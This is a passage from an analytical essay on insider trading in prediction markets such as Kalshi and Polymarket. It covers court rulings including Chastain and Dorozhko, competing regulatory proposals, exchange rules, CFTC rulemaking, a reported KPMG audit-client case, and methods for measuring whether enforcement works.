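Wire fraud charges avoid that question but raise another, which is whether the information had commercial value to the company. Nathaniel Chastain, an executive at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, bought items that he knew the company was about to feature on its website. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Vacates NFT “Insider Trading” Conviction in United States v. Chastain* (2025) explains that the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, overturned his conviction in July 2025 because the trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict him even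 if the information had no commercial value to OpenSea.

Judge José Cabranes disagreed. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, he relied on a 1987 Supreme Court case about the Wall Street Journal, in which it was enough that the newspaper had lost the exclusive use of its own information. That test would protect more of the secrets that nobody sells.

The majority's test has the same limits as the property argument, which is why Macey and Enriques approve of it. The test makes wire fraud hard to prove when the secret belongs to a prize committee or a couple. In 2022 the same court had also held that a government agency's confidential plans for its decisions are not property under the fraud statutes. The separate rule on federal employees' use of government information partly fills that gap. Mitts and Ofir want the CFTC to confirm that Rule 180.1 also covers the duties of confidentiality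 that soldiers, officials and company insiders owe.

### When the thief owed nobody anything

The misappropriation theory depends on a breach of trust, so it doesn't fit an outsider who breaks in. The Second Circuit dealt with that situation in *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009).

In October 2007, a Ukrainian named Oleksandr Dorozhko opened a trading account with $42,500. At 2:15 p.m. on October 17, a hacker copied IMS Health's unpublished earnings from a server. Thirty-seven minutes later, Dorozhko began spending almost all his money on options that would pay if IMS shares fell sharply within days. The company announced poor earnings that afternoon, the shares fell about 28% the next morning, and he made $286,457. The SEC alleged that he was the hacker.

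The trial judge refused to freeze the money. She reasoned that trading could be deceptive under this law only if the trader had breached a duty, and Dorozhko owed none to IMS or to the firm that ran the server. She noted that in more than seventy years no federal court had applied the law to someone who simply stole information and traded on it.

The appeals court disagreed, in an opinion also written by Judge Cabranes. Silence is fraud only if a person has a duty to speak, but a lie can be fraud without that duty. A hacker who pretends to be someone else to get into a system is "plainly deceptive". One who exploits a weakness in the code might be committing "mere theft", and the court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which had happened.

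Under that ruling, two hackers could steal the same document, place the same bets and do the same damage, yet only one might have committed securities fraud. The distinction doesn't depend on accuracy or harm to the owner. Both would still have broken computer intrusion laws. Rule 180.1 also covers information obtained through deception, so the same question could arise if a hacker bet on event contracts.

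The rules apply to the five sources of advantage as follows:

| How the trader knows | *O'Hagan* (shares) | Rule 180.1 (event contracts, if they are swaps) | Wire fraud after *Chastain* | *Dorozhko* (shares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better analysis of public facts | No | No | No | No |
| Lawful research | No | No | No | No |
| A leak | Yes, if someone breached a duty | Yes, if someone breached a duty | Only if the secret had commercial value to its owner | Not needed, since *O'Hagan* applies |
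| A hack | No, an outsider owes no duty | Yes, if the hacker used deception | Only if the secret had commercial value to its owner | Yes if the hacker posed as someone else, unclear if he exploited a flaw |
| Control of the event | No, if the plans are the trader's own | Not for using his own plans, but yes if he lies to other traders | Not for using his own plans | No |

The third row is more complicated when the trader heard the secret from somebody else. In a 1983 case about shares, the Supreme Court held that the listener is liable only if the person who told him breached a duty in return for some benefit, and the listener knew or should have known about the breach. The fraternity brothers who reportedly heard about Jeff Bezos's Super Bowl plans from his stepson would probably not be liable under that test, even though their information was as good as an insider's.

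Polymarket's rules are broader than the law in some of these cases. Since March they have forbidden trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, as well as bets by people who can influence the outcome (Fortune, 2026). A hacker who trades on what he stole breaks those rules however he got in, but the offshore exchange may be able to close his account without learning who he is.

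## Which rules would keep useful information and limit the harm?

Employers, prosecutors, regulators and exchanges can all act against people who trade on secrets, and scholars disagree mostly about which should. None of the four main proposals would stop the man who timed the Super Bowl anthem.

### Four proposals

Robin Hanson would let insiders trade and make the owners of secrets responsible for protecting them. For example, Costco could forbid its staff to bet on markets about its hot dog and dismiss anyone who did. The exchange would not have to ask where a trader's information came from.

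Macey and Enriques would keep the existing rules against breaches of confidence, though they think enforcing them matters less in prediction markets than in the stock market. Their main proposal is a presumption against listing a contract if its outcome depends on one person's decision, a referee's discretion or a compromised settlement source. The same presumption would apply if the event would do grave harm and a forecast of it has little value. The exchange could overcome the presumption with safeguards, such as position limits or an independent check on the result, or by showing that businesses need the contract for hedging. If bets on single pitches were not listed, for example, nobody would have to prove why a pitcher threw a ball.

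Mitts and Ofir put more weight on liability. They want the CFTC to confirm that soldiers, officials and company insiders are liable when they break a duty of confidentiality. Liability deters only people who expect to be caught, so it works best if platforms watch for suspicious trades and know who their customers are.

Matthew Turk, John Holden and Todd Haugh, the three Indiana professors, argue on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that existing legal tools are ample. The CFTC's anti-fraud rule covers an employee who bets on an unreleased product and a team trainer who bets on an undisclosed injury. Laws against manipulation cover whoever heated the thermometer in Paris. Platforms can ban whole categories of traders in their terms of service, and employers can specify which information their staff may not bet on. Unlike Macey and Enriques, the professors would deal with contracts that one person can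 control by treating any rigging as an automatic violation and prosecuting it aggressively afterwards.

### A soldier, a search-engine employee and a campaign

The proposals differ less in their results than in who does the work:

| Proposal | Soldier who bets on a secret raid | Search-engine employee who bets on unpublished rankings | Campaign that bets on its own poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | The army enforces its secrecy agreement | The company decides whether staff may bet | Allowed |
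| Macey and Enriques | Prosecutors use existing laws on secrets and fraud | Prosecutors use the existing anti-fraud rule | Allowed |
| Mitts and Ofir | Fraud, because he owes the state a duty | Fraud, because the employee owes the company a duty | Allowed |
| Turk, Holden and Haugh | Prosecutors use existing law | Existing law, backed by the company's own policy | Allowed |

The last column follows from the principle behind each proposal. A campaign that trades on its own poll breaches nobody's trust, but an aide who secretly used the poll to bet for himself would breach the campaign's trust.

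Deterring the soldier would barely worsen the forecast. His account, Burdensome-Mix, bought 436,000 contracts on Maduro's fall, and the price that evening was still roughly 10 cents. His trades could have harmed the operation, and a prosecution comes too late to prevent that. Refusing to list the contract would prevent it, at least on that exchange.

It is unclear whether Macey and Enriques would have refused the "Maduro out by January 31" contract. It was a contract on regime change, and they see no problem with one on regime change in Iran, though they would not allow one on a biological attack on Israel. They would also exclude contracts that give people a severe incentive to disclose confidential information. That could cover the Maduro contract, but also a great many others about governments.

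Banning all such contracts would lose some honest forecasting. A week before the February strike on Iran, the contract with a December deadline stood at 75 cents, which was a useful warning to anyone with family or a business in the region. An exchange could keep contracts like that and drop the ones with near deadlines. Someone who knew the date and bought the February contract at 20 cents made a return of 400%, while the December contract would have returned 33%. With only distant deadlines, people would profit much less from leaking a date, and an enemy would learn less from the price about whether an attack was coming that night. The public would lose the forecast of when the strike would come, but prices contained little information about timing anyway. I am more worried about the known tendency of distant contracts to drift toward 50 cents.

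**The search-engine employee.** Here too, keeping the insider out would have lost almost no information. Five days before Google published its list, the eventual winner's implied chance was 0.2%, despite the bets that prosecutors say the employee placed. Macey and Enriques would probably still let exchanges list such a contract, since they think rigging is easy to detect when editors choose the outcome, as with a magazine's person of the year.

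The proposals differ mainly in who has to find the culprit. If Google had to enforce its own contracts without help, as Hanson's approach implies, it would first have to learn which of its employees owned a pseudonymous account. Prosecutors can subpoena the companies that moved the money.

A campaign's private poll is the best case for letting private information into a price. Suppose a candidate trades at 50 cents, and a good private poll shows that her chance is really 60%. If her campaign buys until the price reaches 60 cents, the expected squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.24. The Nobel leak reduced the error much more at the time, but it came so late that it lowered the average over 30 days by only about 0.011. The poll would lower that average by 0.01 if the campaign traded a month before the election, and people would have the whole month to use the better forecast.

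The case for letting campaigns trade on their own polls is weaker because a campaign wants its candidate's price to be high. It would buy after a good poll and probably not trade after a bad one. It might also buy after a bad poll to get better headlines, and a rich campaign could afford to keep doing this for weeks. Other traders can allow for this bias if they know who is buying, which suggests letting campaigns trade under their own names. A campaign that published its trades would give up part of its profit, but it was going to pay for the poll anyway.

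### What the platforms forbid

Kalshi and Polymarket currently forbid more than any of the four proposals would. According to Macey and Enriques, both rewrote their rules in early 2026 to keep politicians out of markets on their own races, athletes out of markets on their own sports, and employees out of contracts tied to their employers. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same general point that some exchanges ban conduct that the CFTC and the Justice Department may be unable to pursue as unlawful.

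These bans depend on who the trader is, so they are much easier to apply than a rule about misusing information. An exchange can check where someone works but usually not what she has read. However, a blanket ban also excludes people who have no secret information. A Google accountant who has never seen the search rankings can't bet on them, even if she has studied the published rules more carefully than anyone else.

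Kalshi's enforcement staff check social media and employment records for links between suspicious bettors and events. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that they also match customers' names against federal election filings, because the exchange doesn't let salaried campaign staff trade on elections. So Kalshi blocks many of the people who would know about a campaign's private poll, even if the campaign doesn't object to their trading.

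Robert DeNault, Kalshi's head of enforcement, told ABC News that the matching had prevented "hundreds of cases of insider trading". A safer claim is that it stopped hundreds of trades by people on a list, some of whom may have known nothing useful. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it passed that number in the first quarter of 2026, at least four times the average rate for 2025. Trading was also growing quickly, so the figures don't show whether Kalshi was looking harder, had more insiders, or had more customers.

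Kalshi has also suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races, but some markets with obvious insiders are harder to police. Kalshi bettors predicted the winner of a season of the reality show *Survivor* with remarkable accuracy. The show airs months after filming, so the contestants, the crew and anyone they told could have known the result, and no public filing lists all of those people.

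Macey and Enriques expect exchanges to protect their customers without being forced to, because an exchange that loses its uninformed traders loses its business. That is plausible, but an exchange earns money from trading, not from accurate prices. In the earlier example with 900 bettors, the exchange has the most traders when no insiders take part, but the price then stays at 50 cents and gives no information about the outcome. A profit-seeking exchange might therefore enforce its rules more strictly than is good for accuracy. In Gill's model, accuracy eventually falls as enforcement tightens, and Kalshi would then reach that point sooner than a market run for its forecasts.

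Strict rules on one exchange may also send insiders to another, as allegedly happened when a US-regulated exchange turned Van Dyke away and he went to Polymarket's offshore one.

### What the government has done

On February 25, 2026, CFTC staff issued an advisory about two traders whom an exchange had already disciplined. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026) cites it as dealing with the agency's enforcement authority over event contracts. According to Macey and Enriques, the staff wrote that the traders had "potentially" violated the agency's anti-fraud rule. The advisory matters mainly as a warning that the CFTC may still act against traders whom an exchange has fined.

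**The listing rule.** Federal law allows the CFTC to prohibit event contracts that involve certain activities, including war, terrorism and gaming, if it decides that they are contrary to the public interest. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), proposed on June 12 and open for comment until July 27, sets out how the agency would make that decision. Some general policy is needed because exchanges listed more than 8,000 contracts in May 2026 alone, up from about 220 in all of 2021, and no agency could weigh each one separately.

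According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*, the proposal considered contracts involving war, terrorism or assassination "highly likely" to be contrary to the public interest. The agency classed elections as contests, not gaming, which leaves room for markets where a campaign's poll would be useful.

For sports contracts, Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) lists factors that count against a contract, including dependence on injuries, officiating or a single play. Contracts with these features are close to the ones Macey and Enriques would refuse. The CFTC stressed in the proposal that a contract isn't contrary to the public interest just because it involves war, gaming or another activity named in the law.

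The CFTC also included the misuse of private information among the factors, which goes beyond whether a trader can control the outcome. A contract on an unannounced product launch might fail on that ground even though no trader could rig the launch. Applied strictly, this factor would remove the markets in which insiders know the most, along with any information outsiders could add.

On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved the final rule, which amends its Regulation 40.11 and adds a new appendix. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that the press release gave no details of the provisions.

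Whatever its terms, the rule applies only to exchanges the CFTC supervises. The Maduro and Google bets that led to prosecutions took place on Polymarket's offshore exchange. A U.S. ban on war contracts would stop Kalshi from offering them, but people who are abroad or willing to hide their location could still trade them offshore.

On November 23 the CFTC approved a separate rule on the data that exchanges must report. The rule creates a new framework for certain fully collateralized event contracts, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). Traders in a fully collateralized contract pay in advance everything they could lose, as the two buyers of Yes and No do in the Costco example.

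A CFTC rule that takes effect on January 29, 2027 requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This data should make position limits more effective. A limit of 50,000 contracts would have cut the Maduro profit from about $400,000 to $46,000, but only if the exchange could tell when a second account belonged to the same person. The limit would equally restrict a researcher trading on a private poll.

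Macey and Enriques count at least eight bills on insider trading in prediction markets introduced in Congress by August 2026. Two of them, H.R. 7004 in the House and S. 4188 in the Senate, are both called the Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act of 2026 and would ban federal officials and staff from using private information to trade on these markets. Of the three cases, these bills would affect only the soldier's. A law that named event contracts would also settle whether the existing rule on officials' use of government information covers a bet like the one on Maduro.

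Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027. A House committee has been investigating insider trading on Kalshi and Polymarket since May.

### The auditor's secrets

In September 2026, American authorities were preparing insider trading charges in a new kind of case, against an employee of the accounting firm KPMG, according to InternetUA's *Ставки на Polymarket принесли азартному гравцю $22 тис* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on a Wall Street Journal investigation. Tupikova (2026), in *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*, had reported on September 14 that charges were expected.

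Nineteen linked Polymarket accounts, which kept moving money between themselves, traded 42 contracts on whether companies would beat analysts' earnings forecasts. The contracts covered 18 companies that KPMG audits, including Wells Fargo, Home Depot and DoorDash. The accounts lost on one contract and made about $22,000 in total.

How likely 41 wins out of 42 would be by luck depends on the prices the accounts paid. If they paid a fair price of 80 cents each time, luck would produce a record that good about once in 1,000 attempts. At a fair price of 95 cents, it would do so 37% of the time. The better evidence is that the same accounts did noticeably worse on companies with other auditors. A trader who was good at reading financial statements, or who bought only near-certainties, should have done about equally well on both groups. The same kind of comparison made the newswire study convincing,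 but this one is far smaller, and journalists who search enough trading accounts will find some odd patterns by chance.

If the allegations are right, the case weakens Macey and Enriques' argument that most insiders in these markets have only one secret to trade on, because someone inside an audit firm may see new secrets every quarter. The profits were small, averaging about $520 a contract, but repeated small bets leave a long record, and that record revealed the pattern.

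KPMG said that it has zero tolerance for trading on clients' private information and is strengthening its monitoring. An audit firm could require staff to disclose their prediction market accounts, as it might with shareholdings. This would deter careless employees and give the firm a clear reason to dismiss anyone who hid an account, but it would not expose pseudonymous accounts that employees failed to disclose. Polymarket said that it regularly refers suspicious trades to law enforcement, as it did with the Burdensome-Mix account.

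Contracts on company earnings may also bring in another regulator, which raises the question of which agency should oversee them. The SEC is monitoring prediction markets for insider trading and fraud (Stephanie, 2026, *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading*). An auditor who knows a company's profits could buy its shares or a contract on those profits, so a rule that covered only the shares would push some of that trading into the contract.

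### How to measure whether enforcement works

Kalshi's investigation totals measure its enforcement effort but not whether spreads narrowed, bettors stayed or prices improved. The stock market studies suggest that enforcement makes prices more accurate where outsiders can do good research, but these studies compare whole countries over many years.

A better test would compare two exchanges before and after a rule that applies to only one of them. The rulebook changes of early 2026 are a poor choice, because Kalshi and Polymarket made them in the same quarter. The reporting rule of January 2027 is more promising, since it applies to Kalshi and not to Polymarket's offshore exchange. A researcher could take events that both exchanges list and on which a few people might have inside knowledge, and measure the average spread (these numbers are invented):

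| Exchange | Spread before the rule | Spread after the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 6.0 cents | 5.0 cents | −1.0 cent |
| Polymarket's offshore exchange | 7.0 cents | 6.6 cents | −0.4 cents |

Spreads fell on both platforms, perhaps because more market makers had arrived. The extra fall of 0.6 cents on Kalshi would be the estimated effect of the rule. The researcher should then repeat the calculation for contracts on inflation or stock indices, where hardly anyone has inside knowledge. If Kalshi's spreads also fell by an extra 0.6 cents on those contracts, insiders were probably not the reason.

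A narrower spread would suggest that market makers expect fewer insiders, but it wouldn't show that prices had become more accurate. Testing accuracy requires measuring the squared error of prices at fixed times before each event. If the critics of insider trading are right, prices a week or a month ahead should improve as outsiders resume their research, but prices in the last hours could get worse because fewer leaks would reach them. A researcher who scored only the final price could therefore conclude that enforcement had made prices less accurate, even if it had improved them for most of the contract's life.

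Measuring a change in accuracy also takes far more data than measuring a change in spreads. At a fair price of 30 cents, the squared error is 0.49 three times in ten and 0.09 the rest of the time, so it varies a great deal between markets by chance. The average is 0.21, and if leaks account for about 5% of accuracy, a rule that changed the number of leaks would move that average by about 0.01 at most. Detecting that change would take roughly 5,400 settled markets in each of four groups (each exchange before and after the rule), and more if many of the markets depend on the same events. Bartlett and O'Hara had about 15,500 single-name markets on Kalshi, but many fewer would have a close match on Polymarket.

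Traders also make the comparison harder. Some copy prices from one exchange to the other, so an improvement in Kalshi's prices would spread to Polymarket and make the rule look less effective. Insiders who left Kalshi for Polymarket's offshore exchange would widen spreads there, which would make the rule look more effective. And because the CFTC announced the rule two months ahead, some people will have changed their behaviour before it took effect.

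An exchange could avoid several of these problems by running an experiment. Kalshi could randomly choose half of its new single-name markets for a stricter check, such as asking every buyer of more than $1,000 to declare any connection to the event. It could then compare the two halves over the same weeks, using the data it already holds on who traded. Insiders might choose the unchecked markets, so the experiment would work best if traders didn't learn which markets had the check until they placed a large order.
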